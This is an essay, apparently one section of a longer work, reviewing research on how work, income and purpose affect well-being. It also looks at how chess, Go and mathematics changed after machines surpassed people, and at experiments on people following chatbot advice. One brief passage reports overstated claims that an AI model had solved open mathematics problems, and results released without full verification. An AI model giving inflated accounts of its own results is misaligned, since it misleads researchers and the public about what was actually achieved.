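Hussam and colleagues studied Rohingya refugees living in camps in southern Bangladesh after fleeing ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. The refugees cannot legally take formal jobs. Only 11 per cent of the sample had worked in the previous month, and participants spent an average of eight hours of their waking day on leisure such as napping or sitting idle.

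The researchers recruited 745 adults, five in each of 149 blocks of the camps, and randomly assigned whole blocks to one of three groups for eight weeks. Everyone answered a short weekly survey, for which the control group got 50 taka (about $0.60) a week. The cash group got 450 taka a week. The work group also got about 450 taka a week, but worked for it an average of three days a week. On those days, they walked around their block four times and recorded on picture sheets what fifteen of their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in total.

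Work improved a combined index of mental and social well-being by 0.21 units compared with the control group. The same money without the work improved it by only 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. The job reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations. In a separate trial, a year of weekly counselling for Rohingya refugees reduced it by 0.15. The workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, and they could hardly have faked those results to please their employers.

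At the end, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked how little they would accept for it. About 70 per cent were willing to work for nothing. The researchers then offered these volunteers 200 taka, roughly the average participant's savings, to answer a short survey instead. Most refused, so about 55 per cent of all the workers gave up that money to keep working unpaid. Nearly everyone who had wanted the extra week then completed the work. In their abstract, Hussam and colleagues give a single figure of 66 per cent for those willing to work for free.

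The trial also tested some of Jahoda's ideas about why work helps, though less rigorously. The researchers gave a random subset of the workers a calendar of their working days in advance, and this extra structure made no difference to how they felt. People who had spent more time idle before the trial gained no more than the others. The workers spoke to slightly more people, but mostly on days when they weren't working. These results don't rule out Jahoda's theory, because even workers without a calendar had a more structured week than people with no job.

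The clearest change was in how people saw their place in the family. The researchers asked them to rank themselves against the most respected and valuable member of their family, who counted as a ten. People with a job ranked themselves higher than people who got the same amount in cash. Men's rankings rose with the job and fell with the cash, while women's rose with both. The effect on people's rank in their community was smaller, and it largely disappeared once the researchers took family rank into account.

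This result is troubling for anyone who expects a public income to solve the problem of purpose. Both groups of men brought home the same money, but only those who had worked for it felt more valuable to their families. The families may have depended on the money but had no need for the work that earned it, which was counting neighbours. If so, the men valued having provided the money themselves, and a public income would take that away. However, their socially conservative community expects men to earn a living, and they might have felt differently if no man they knew had a job.

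The people who ran the trial also gave the job its purpose. They told the workers that charities needed better information about life in the camps to plan their services, and the refugees had good reason to believe this. We don't know how many would have worked unpaid if they had been told that a camera was already counting their neighbours more accurately.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Ninety years after the original study, the Austrian public employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The programme ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Kasy and Lehner helped to design it as an experiment. They matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, sex, education and other characteristics, and a random draw decided which member of each pair started first. The early group began work in December 2020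 and the late group in April 2021, so a survey in February 2021 could compare people who had jobs with similar people who were still waiting for one.

A minority of participants found ordinary jobs, usually with a wage subsidy. Most worked for a new social enterprise that restored furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. Social workers fitted the jobs to people's health and experience, and participants could propose their own projects. They had to attend the initial training or risk losing their benefits, but they could refuse the job without penalty. Nobody who completed the training and received an offer turned it down.

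The survey measured each of Jahoda's latent benefits on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column of the table gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the jobs had no effect.

| | Still waiting | Early group | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 6% |
| Social interaction | 0.57 | 0.65 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 16% |
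| Structured time | 0.67 | 0.72 | 17% |

Every measure moved in the direction Jahoda would have predicted, but only the gains in recognition and activity were reasonably clear. Only 43 people answered these questions, so the trial could easily have missed a real improvement in collective purpose. The figures also understate the effect of having a job, because the early group had been employed on only about half the days since the programme began.

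Participants also reported greater well-being, though the experiment found no clear change in depression or anxiety. A year later, both groups still scored higher on the combined benefits of work than unemployed people in similar towns without the programme. That comparison is weaker because only 30 per cent of the people approached in the other towns answered the second survey.

Money may explain part of the improvement. The early group's average income was €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting, and they felt much less financial strain. The trial in Bangladesh avoids this problem because its cash group received as much as its workers. Together, the trials are good evidence that a job can help people in ways its wages don't explain, at least when they have been out of work for a long time and have few other options.

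Both trials also suggest that a purpose can help people even if an authority arranges it. The employment service created most of the jobs in Marienthal, and the researchers invented the one in Bangladesh. But the Austrian participants could refuse a job or suggest something else, so the programme provides little evidence about what would happen if a machine told each resident what to do. Collective purpose, the benefit closest to what the teacher is looking for, was also among the programme's weakest results.

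Some of the benefit may have come from the offer itself. In February 2021, people in the late group were still in training and hadn't yet restored any furniture, but they already rated their social status higher than unemployed people in the other towns rated theirs. Perhaps they thought better of themselves because somebody had a place for them, or perhaps the training helped. Doing the work seems to matter as well, because the refugees in Bangladesh reported lower well-being and more stress the longer it had been since their last working day.

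### Lottery winners and people with a guaranteed income

Lottery winners come closer to Keynes's idle rich, with the advantage that chance picked them. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) analysed survey answers from 3,362 Swedish lottery players, 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared winners with players who had the same chance of winning but won less or nothing. The survey's cover letter didn't mention the lottery, so people had no particular reason to think about their winnings as they answered.

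Each $100,000 won raised overall life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This small gain showed no sign of fading over the years. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were even smaller, and could have been due to chance. Winners were much more satisfied with their finances, which seems to account for most of the rise in their overall satisfaction. They may also have been slightly more satisfied with their spare time.

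Lindqvist and colleagues show that extra money makes people who mostly keep their jobs a little more satisfied and, contrary to popular stories about lottery winners, doesn't ruin them. These results don't establish that people do well when they no longer have to work. Earlier research on the same Swedish lotteries had found that winners reduced their work only modestly. A prize of $100,000 spread over twenty years provides about $6,000 a year, which few people could live on, and only eight respondents had won more than $1 million.

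An American trial measured more directly how people with a guaranteed income use their time. OpenResearch, a non-profit organisation that Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that those who got the larger payments worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others, and spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. On average, they didn't move into better jobs. A companion study of health found that stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second.

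More leisure can be worthwhile, since a tired parent may have excellent reasons to work an hour less and rest. But the trial offers little support for the hope that people with a secure income will soon find some larger project. It doesn't refute that hope either, because most recipients still had jobs. They knew that the payments of $1,000 a month would end after three years, so those with a family to support had good reason not to give up their job for a new pursuit.

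### Why retirees do better than the unemployed

Retirees are better evidence than most lottery winners about life without a job, because they have often stopped working altogether. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (2021), by Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans, is a study of American adults. The researchers estimated the effect of retirement by using the ages at which Americans can claim a public pension, when they become more likely to retire. Comparing retirees with workers directly would be misleading, because people who are ill or already feel aimless may retire early. In a sample of 8,113 adults, retirement increased people's sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who had left jobs they disliked.

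Retirees differ in at least three ways from the villagers of Marienthal, who lost their sense of purpose when they stopped working, and this may explain why the findings differ. Most retirees have a pension they expected, while the villagers had to live on very little. Many retirees choose when to leave and have years to plan what they will do next. Other people also think a retired person has earned her rest, but may wonder why an unemployed person of forty hasn't found a job.

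The last difference seems to matter a lot. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used German survey data to follow people who went straight from unemployment into retirement. They had no job before or after, so their daily lives can't have changed much, but their life satisfaction rose substantially when they retired. People who retired from a job showed little change. The best explanation is that the unemployed had been failing to meet an expectation to work, and retirement released them from it.

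If this is right, a world in which nobody works might hurt people less than unemployment does now, because nobody would expect the teacher to have a job. Some evidence from ordinary unemployment supports this. Andrew Clark found in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, felt less bad when more people around them were out of work. However, *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* found that the current unemployment rate made no difference to the link between unemployment and mental health. That is a cruder test, since a national rate may not reflect how many of the people someone compares herself with are unemployed.

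Most families in Marienthal lost their jobs together and through no fault of their own, but they still became apathetic, so shared circumstances may not be enough to prevent apathy. However, these families were also poor and knew that people elsewhere in Austria still had work. A rich village where nobody had ever expected to work would be a fairer test, but no such village has been studied in this way.

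### Effort that comes to nothing

The loss of status can't explain all of the trouble if people also dislike doing things that seem pointless. Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec tested whether they do in *Man's Search for Meaning: The Case of Legos* (2008). They paid Harvard students to build small Lego figures, starting at $2.00 and paying 11 cents less for each further figure. The students could stop whenever they liked. For half of them, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For the others, the experimenter took each figure apart while they built the next one, then handed back the pieces to be reused.

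Students who could see their figures pile up built 10.6 on average, while those who watched theirs being taken apart as they worked built 7.2, although the pay was the same. Nobody needed the figures in either case, and the experimenter had told all the students that he would take everything apart at the end for the next participant. They seem to have cared whether their work lasted, even for half an hour.

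In another experiment in the same paper, students searched sheets of random letters for pairs. When the experimenter looked over each finished sheet and filed it, students completed about nine sheets. Those whose sheets he shredded immediately completed between six and seven, and those whose sheets he added to a pile without looking completed barely more than that. A small sign that someone had noticed their work was enough to make students continue for longer, even though the task was useless.

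These experiments are fairly encouraging for self-set projects. The teacher's cello playing wouldn't leave a pile of figures, but she could hear herself improve, and the other members of her quartet would notice. A machine that played better wouldn't undo any of this. The results would be more worrying if machines constantly corrected people's efforts, for example if the automated kitchen threw away her soup and replaced it with a better one. But the experiments lasted less than an afternoon and measured how long students kept working for a little money, so they can't show whether a person could spend thirty years on something nobody needed.

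Working with a machine may also change how people feel about working without one. Suqing Wu and colleagues' *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did short writing and brainstorming tasks, some with help from generative AI, and then a different task alone. The AI improved their work on the first task, but the improvement didn't carry over to the second. People who moved from working with AI to working alone felt more in control but were also more bored and less interested in the task.

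This gives the teacher a reason to be careful about how much a machine does in activities she hopes to enjoy for their own sake. If it writes half of her poems, she may find writing the rest dull. But the experiments only measured how people felt within a single session, so the effect might disappear by the next morning. The tasks were also ones few people do for pleasure, such as writing workplace emails, so someone who loves writing poetry might be annoyed by the help instead of bored without it.

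### What changes when nobody is needed

The finding most likely to apply to total automation is that an income doesn't replace everything a job provides. In a trial that compared paid work with an equal amount of cash, refugees gave up money they badly needed in order to keep working. This should worry governments that plan to compensate displaced workers only with money. But the refugees had very little else to do. The teacher could swim, travel or join a choir, so a few hours a week spent counting her neighbours would probably appeal to her much less.

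The harm from losing status is less likely to outlast the transition, when some people still have jobs and others don't. Once nobody worked, people would probably compare something else, such as how well they played the cello, and some would do badly by that standard too. But they would have more standards to choose from, since someone who is bad at music may be the best gardener in the street.

People who had never expected to work might also react differently from the people in these studies. Villagers in Marienthal grew up expecting to work in the factory, and American retirees could look back on a career. A child born after total automation would have neither experience. She might not miss work at all, or she might find it harder to fill her days because she had never learned to organise them around anything. We can't learn which from research on people who have lost a job or retired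 from one.

Feeling well is also different from having a meaningful life. Most of these studies measured distress, satisfaction or happiness, and even the one on retirement measured only whether people felt that they had a purpose. If the teacher scored nine out of ten on all of these measures, a philosopher who thinks meaning requires making a valuable difference could still say that her life lacked meaning. If he also predicted that she would be miserable, the studies could show that he was wrong about that, but not that he was wrong about meaning.

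Above all, nobody in these studies was completely unneeded. The women of Marienthal had families to feed, the refugees believed their tallies would help charities, and the programme's gardeners tended real gardens. Many retirees help look after their grandchildren, and even the Lego builders had friends who would have missed them.

Researchers could get a little closer by repeating the trial in Bangladesh with an additional group. Its members would do the same job for the same pay, but the researchers would tell them truthfully that cameras were already collecting the information more accurately. If these workers gained as much as the others, and as many of them volunteered to continue without pay, the redundancy argument would be weaker as a prediction of how people will feel. If the benefit disappeared, there would be more reason to fear that unnecessary work can't give people what necessary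 work does. Either way, the workers' families would still depend on them, and no researcher could ethically take that away.

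## Chess, Go and mathematics after machines overtook people

The refugees, lottery winners and retirees in those studies had no machine competing with them. Chess players have had one since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go players have had one since 2016, and mathematicians may now be in the same position. These players and mathematicians don't live under total automation, since they can still be useful elsewhere, but their experience shows what can happen to an activity once everyone knows a machine does it better.

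### Chess since Deep Blue

FIDE, the international chess federation, listed 24,085 rated tournament players in July 1997, two months after Kasparov's defeat, according to OlimpBase, an archive of its old lists. By May 2025 it listed 502,209, according to ChessBase's *Chess Statistics Today* (2025). These figures exaggerate the growth, because FIDE used to list only strong players. Its minimum rating was 2000 from 1993 and fell to 1000 in the 2010s, which let in many people who would not have counted in 1997 (Lichess, *FIDE Ratings Revisited*).

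A fairer comparison starts after that change and includes only active players, those who have played in a tournament in the past year. *Rating analytics* (Migla, 2019) reports that FIDE had 166,862 of them in December 2018, a year after DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself within hours to play better than any human. *FIDE Rating List* (Chess for All Ages, 2025) reports a total of over 486,000 players in January 2025, of whom over 292,000 were inactive, leaving about 194,000 active. The number of active players therefore rose by roughly 16 per cent in six years, despite a pandemic.

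US Chess (2023), the American national federation, reported that its membership fell to 52,000 during the pandemic, its lowest level since 1983, then rose to a record of nearly 109,000 by July 2023. Membership had therefore about doubled in forty years, during which computers overtook every grandmaster. Online growth has been much faster. Chess.com had 100 million members in December 2022 and has since announced that it has 250 million (*Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members*, 2026), though a member is anyone who has opened an account, and many may have stopped playing.

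Chess programs, which players call engines, may have had little to do with this growth, but they clearly didn't stop people from playing. They haven't drawn the audience away from human players either. In *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, a Go teacher called Ashe estimates that at most a few hundred people at a time watch the yearly Computer Chess Championship online. Human players still compete for large prizes, such as the $250,000 that Magnus Carlsen won at the Esports World Cup in 2025.

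Players use engines to prepare openings and to find their mistakes after a game. Spectators can follow a bar on the screen that shows the engine's estimate of who is winning, so they may know that a champion has blundered before he does. They watch to see whether he will find the best move, even though they could get it from an engine on any phone.

### Lee Sedol's reasons for leaving Go

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. He retired three years later and has explained his decision in several ways. According to the headline of a 2019 interview with the Yonhap news agency, listed in the *'AlphaGo' directory*, he quit because he could not beat AI players. In a 2024 interview, which bq (2024) shared in *Defeated by A.I., a Legend in the Board Game Go Warns*, he said he could no longer enjoy the game. In February 2026 a forum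 thread, smatovic's *Article* (2026), quoted him telling the journalist Michelle Kim that he had learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

The first explanation applies to very few people. One reader of the 2024 interview distinguished two reasons for loving Go, that you might become the best player in the world and that it is fun to play with other people. A machine removes only the hope of becoming the best. The chemistry teacher was never going to be the best swimmer in her town, so she would lose nothing of this kind.

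His complaint about the answer key is more worrying because it could apply to amateurs as well as champions. If he valued Go partly because people were working out together how to play it, that value could disappear even while more people than ever were playing.

Other professionals, however, carried on. Shin Jin-seo, now ranked first in the world, trains with AI and is much stronger than Lee was. Lee has compared the gap between them to the difference between heaven and earth, as 장 (2026) reports in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*.

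### What professionals learned from the machine

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to compare each move with the one the program would have played. Professionals began to make significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unrecorded moves more often, and these were more likely to be good than earlier new moves had been.

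It isn't clear how deep the improvement goes. *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, a separate analysis of 749,190 professional moves, also found fewer and smaller errors, with the greatest improvement early in the game. Players' choices had moved closer to the program's, and young players had improved most. Ashe re-examined data from this kind of research and argues that all the improvement comes before about move 60. Until then, players can repeat memorised sequences. After that they have to think for themselves, and Ashe sees no sign that they do this better than they used to.

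One reader suggested another explanation, that people may find a program's ideas easiest to absorb in the opening. Both explanations fit the pattern. To tell them apart, researchers could study games in which the opponent makes an unusual move early, so that players can't rely on memory.

Players can make more new moves without their play becoming more varied, because everyone may soon copy the same new moves. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined the first eight moves in nearly 70,000 professional Go games and found that players had greatly changed which opening patterns they used, and that openings had become less diverse. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, even Shin Jin-seo matches the AI's choice over 37 per cent of the time.

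Players also spend less time learning from one another. *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, an article in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo, quotes an official of the Korea Baduk Association, the country's Go federation, who says that people have gradually stopped meeting to study in groups. The Sosohoe, a long-established study group for professionals, has lost its reason to meet because each member could learn more at home from a program, though nobody decided that the group should end.

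People looking at figures for participation or quality of play could easily overlook that loss. The chemistry teacher's best reason to join a choir may be the other singers, so the loss would matter more to the teacher than whether everyone sang better.

### Hundreds of papers in a day

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, created FrontierMath to test AI systems on difficult mathematics. Its hardest problems are in a section called Tier 4. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent.

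Tier 4 problems have answers that Epoch can check against, whereas researchers work on unsolved problems. AI companies had claimed to have solved some of those too. *The Decoder's account of a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that an OpenAI manager announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had only found solutions that were already published. The claims of 2026 were more substantial. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that in May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and presents ten further results. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting of the ten used other mathematicians' recent ideas without proper credit.

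In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says the model took about 88 hours to develop it. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant.

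By mid-October, mathematicians had confirmed few of these results. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day because of a sign error, and corrected 14 others. A representative told Retraction Watch that the company had released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Independent experts had not confirmed the most famous claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

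OpenAI also supplied versions of many of the results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A successful check is strong evidence that the steps are correct, but people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean version leaves out the requirement that the two numbers be prime. That statement is easy to prove, and the computer will accept the proof, but the original problem will still be unsolved.

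It is too early to say that machines have overtaken mathematicians at everything they do. But even if only a tenth of the 372 groups hold up, that would be about 37, more than most mathematicians could hope to produce in a career.

### What is left for mathematicians

For now, people still have to make sense of the papers that machines produce. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He thought the paper so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Mathematicians could spend years checking such papers and explaining them to one another. But this work depends on the machines' papers being badly explained, and OpenAI has said that its future releases should have better explanations.

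Terence Tao, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, worries that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten it" before a paper appears (quoted in Willison, 2026). He says this keeps the original project from reaching its full potential and gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. He may have been thinking of the Navier–Stokes problem. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on it, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies.

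Tao's remark suggests that mathematicians get more from a problem than its solution. A mathematician who spends four years on a problem may fail to solve it but still invent a method that works elsewhere. If a machine solves the problem in an afternoon, she has less reason to start, and nobody will know what she would have found along the way. A better machine might find the method too, but she would still miss the experience of working on the problem for four years.

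Buckmaster told Business Insider that the October release had wiped out the entire research programmes of some early-career mathematicians, according to *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* in Tom's Hardware. Some of them also feared that they had helped train their own replacement by using AI tools. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University thinks the whole field could face huge problems if people respond by keeping their work to themselves.

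A doctoral student whose problem was on the list could still learn why the theorem is true, and might enjoy that as much as proving it. Mathematicians have always valued understanding, and nobody else can do it for her. But under its present rules, her university will not give her a doctorate for understanding a machine's proof, and no department will hire her for it. She would lose the career that gave her time for understanding, the part of mathematics that matters most to her.

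### Why the survival of chess says little about research

An essay in Nautilus argues that science would survive a superintelligence. It points out that chess flourished after Deep Blue, that people still run marathons although cars are faster, and that Swiss watchmakers recovered from the invention of the quartz watch by making ever more elaborate mechanical ones. People turned out to care more about craft and meaning than about usefulness. The essay predicts that scientists will do the same, and will spend their time trying to understand what the machines have found.

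Nobody ever needed a chess game to produce anything. When Kasparov lost to a computer, chess players lost their claim to be the best, but nothing else about the game had to change. They could ban engines from tournaments without making anybody worse off, whereas medical researchers who banned a machine that found cures would harm patients.

People also pay for chess to watch other people play, while governments mostly pay for research to get the results. Lederman gives the example of William Shanks, a Victorian mathematician who calculated π to 707 digits by hand, with a mistake at the 527th, and spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers. By the 1940s a machine could produce the table in a day. Hardly anyone has taken up calculating such tables for fun. Chess is a poor guide because we forget the activities that didn't survive.

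The watchmakers' example is less reassuring than Nautilus suggests. The craft survived, but only after the quartz watch had devastated the industry, and the watchmakers who lost their jobs in the 1970s were not the ones who later made luxury watches. The same could happen in mathematics, with a few people admired for proving theorems unaided and many others no longer in the profession.

Pure mathematics may be closer to chess than medicine is. Many of its results have no practical use, and mathematicians could agree to leave some problems to people, much as chess players agree to leave their phones outside. That would turn part of research into a game in Suits's sense. This might work for someone who loves the struggle of finding a proof, but it would appeal less to someone who wants to discover something nobody knows, because a company could publish the answer at any moment.

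### Playing moves that came from a machine

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo won two of three games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, with a two-stone head start worth about 18 points. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes the second game, in which KataGo began one of the long opening sequences that AI has introduced to Go. Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without a mistake. Later he had to choose between connecting his stones and attacking. KataGo calculated that attacking gave him a lower chance of winning, and he had said beforehand that he would avoid fights. But he attacked with his 102nd move, cut KataGo's central group in two and won.

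The 102nd move was Shin's own. The first fifty were partly his too, although he had learned the sequence from machines, because he had to know when it was safe to follow. Players have also always memorised stronger players' openings. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes the commentator Park Jung-sang, who thinks that without ten years of training with AI, even a three-stone head start would have been difficult for a human. Park may be right, and Shin's success in the middle of the game is some evidence against Ashe's view that only openings have improved. But Shin is one exceptional player, and he said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently on those terms.

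Ashe's own pupils, by contrast, played in an online practice league with no prizes or ratings, where cheating could gain them only a better reputation in the school. Ashe nevertheless estimates that about half of them used AI in at least one game, and that one in ten did so habitually. Those who used it usually meant to play normally, but got stuck and looked at the program already running on their other screen. When Ashe talked to them later, they said they had kept artistic control and the program had only helped them express their own ideas.

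These are one teacher's recollections, and Ashe says the essay isn't meant as rigorous proof. But they suggest that people can feel a choice is theirs even when they would never have made it without help. Once the program has shown a player a good move, it looks natural, and she can't easily tell whether she would have found it, because recognising a good move takes much less skill than coming up with one. Ryu Dong-wan, a professional who trains about thirty young players in Seoul, has a similar worry. *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’*, in the Kyunghyang Shinmun, quotes him as saying that children who keep getting quick answers from AI may lose the ability to think for themselves.

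The chemistry teacher should therefore be cautious about her feeling that she chose the cello freely. But she still does all the practising after a machine recommends the cello, whereas a pupil who copies a program's moves lets it play his game for him. She is more like the pupil if she asks the machine every morning what to do next, because then it makes the decisions she would otherwise have made during her day.

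### A better move is not a better goal

Go players already follow much of the advice they get from programs stronger than they are, and they often benefit. Their experience doesn't show that people could safely rely on a superintelligence to tell them how to live, because Go has rules that determine who wins. Partly because of those rules, KataGo could become very strong by playing itself millions of times and learning from the result of each game. The rules also give players a reason to trust its advice, since they can play on from any move they doubt and see what happens. No such rules determine which lives are worthwhile, so there is no similar way to train a machine to judge them or to check its answers.

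KataGo also evaluates moves on the assumption that the player wants to win. Suppose it gives a player a 62 per cent chance of winning if she plays a safe, dull move and 58 per cent if she starts a fight, so it recommends the safe move. If she would rather have an exciting game, she has to decide whether the excitement is worth a chance of winning that is four percentage points lower, because the program doesn't calculate how much excitement matters to her.

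According to the 경향신문 article, Shin Jin-seo said at an event marking ten years since AlphaGo that AI looks for the answer that wins, but that it is also important to think about why one plays Go. He said he used to play simply to win or lose, and now wants to play games that he can explain.

The mathematical results leave the same question open. OpenAI's model answered questions the company gave it. A future system may well choose good problems too, and people could partly test its choices by seeing which ones led to other discoveries. Success would show that the system had good judgement about mathematics, but not whether a particular student should spend her life on mathematics rather than playing the cello.

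KataGo's limits mean that success at Go is no evidence that a superintelligence could give good advice about goals. In 2019 a program could have shown Lee Sedol the best move in almost any position, but it had learned nothing from playing Go that could tell him whether to retire. These limits don't prove that a superintelligence couldn't give such advice, because it would know far more than a Go program.

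## Experiments on whether people follow AI advice and gain from it

Unlike a game of Go, advice about how to live has no final score, so researchers have to choose what to measure. Some record whether people follow the advice, some ask how good people think it is, and a few check whether people end up better off. The results can differ depending on the measure, since a chemistry teacher might take up the cello because a chatbot suggested it and be no happier a year later, or she might call the advice wise and not follow it.

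### Personal advice from GPT-4o

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) measured whether people followed a chatbot's advice and whether it did them good. The team, led from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents, who each chatted for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of participants reported what they had done since and how they felt.

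Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, whom the chatbot also advised, although nobody had told it to. When the researchers gave the model information about a person's circumstances, the figure rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. People weren't much more cautious when their problems were serious, and 62 per cent of those who rated their problem as very severe said they had followed the advice.

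The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, satisfaction and similar matters into one well-being score. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better, so any advantage from personal advice was probably tiny.

People who followed the advice felt better than people who ignored it, but this was just as true in the hobby group. The researchers randomly assigned the conversations, not whether people acted on them, and those who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to act and to improve anyway.

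Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the advice was better than no conversation or than talking to a friend. The researchers also relied on people's reports of whether they had followed the advice. Good advice may not affect a general measure of well-being. Someone who asks how to raise a problem with her manager may get a sound answer and use it without becoming measurably happier.

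### Five days with the same adviser

The teacher would probably consult her machine more than once. In a Google DeepMind experiment, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) asked people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The 992 people who completed all five days became more willing to take its advice as the week went on, and came to rate it as more competent and more useful.

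One group's chatbot started each day with no information about the user. The other groups' chatbots used either summaries of earlier conversations or answers to a long survey. On the first day, people whose chatbot was instructed to personalise its answers were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less willing to take its advice than the rest. Personal information can't fully explain this, because the chatbot that used summaries had no earlier conversations to draw on yet. The instructions may have made its advice less welcome. People whose chatbot used the survey partly caught up during the week. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, personal information made people slightly more likely to follow advice, so the effect may depend on how the chatbot personalises its advice.

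By the end of the week, people in two of the three groups were less comfortable than before about asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The group whose chatbot used the survey didn't become less comfortable with asking friends or experts. This change could do serious harm, because the teacher's friends might be the ones to notice that her adviser was steering her badly. But Akbulut and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so the cause might instead be five days of thinking about difficult relationships, which could make anyone warier of asking a friend for help.

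### Moral advice that contradicts itself

In early experiments on moral advice, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, found that ChatGPT answered moral questions inconsistently but still changed people's judgements. This happened even when people knew the advice came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence on them.

Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to tell a wife about her husband's affair, and it advises half of them to tell her and the other half to keep quiet. If the cases are alike and one answer is right, people who follow its advice will be right half the time. An experiment with contradictory advice can therefore show that people are following the chatbot and not just recognising a good answer. The results also cast doubt on any study that asks people how much AI has influenced them.

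*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed this up in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did, but decisions based on negative emotions were harder to shift, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. People who were more afraid of making a wrong decision were more easily influenced by both the expert and the AI, and this wasn't related to how much they trusted AI. The teacher, who worries about wasting ten years, may be one of them.

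However, Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Landes and others in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. This tendency offers some protection from a chatbot that argues poorly, but less from a system that can write a convincing case for either side.

### Advice that people rate as wise

Other researchers ask people to rate moral advice without acting on it. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that people thought a language model's advice rivalled the advice the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives on readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, his New York Times column.

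People may prefer the way one adviser writes. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a 2023 pilot study that tried to reduce this problem. The researchers showed GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing before it answered twenty dilemmas from the same column. They then asked people with experience of ethical decisions which reply was more useful. The writing example makes the comparison fairer, but the participants were still judging advice whose consequences they would never face.

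Expert raters don't entirely solve the problem either. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies with 210 participants in total. Experts ranked advice on well-being from language models above the most popular replies on Reddit, and preferred GPT-4o to its successor, GPT-5, on every measure except sycophancy. GPT-5 does better on most tests of ability, so the ratings probably reflect something besides how much an adviser knows.

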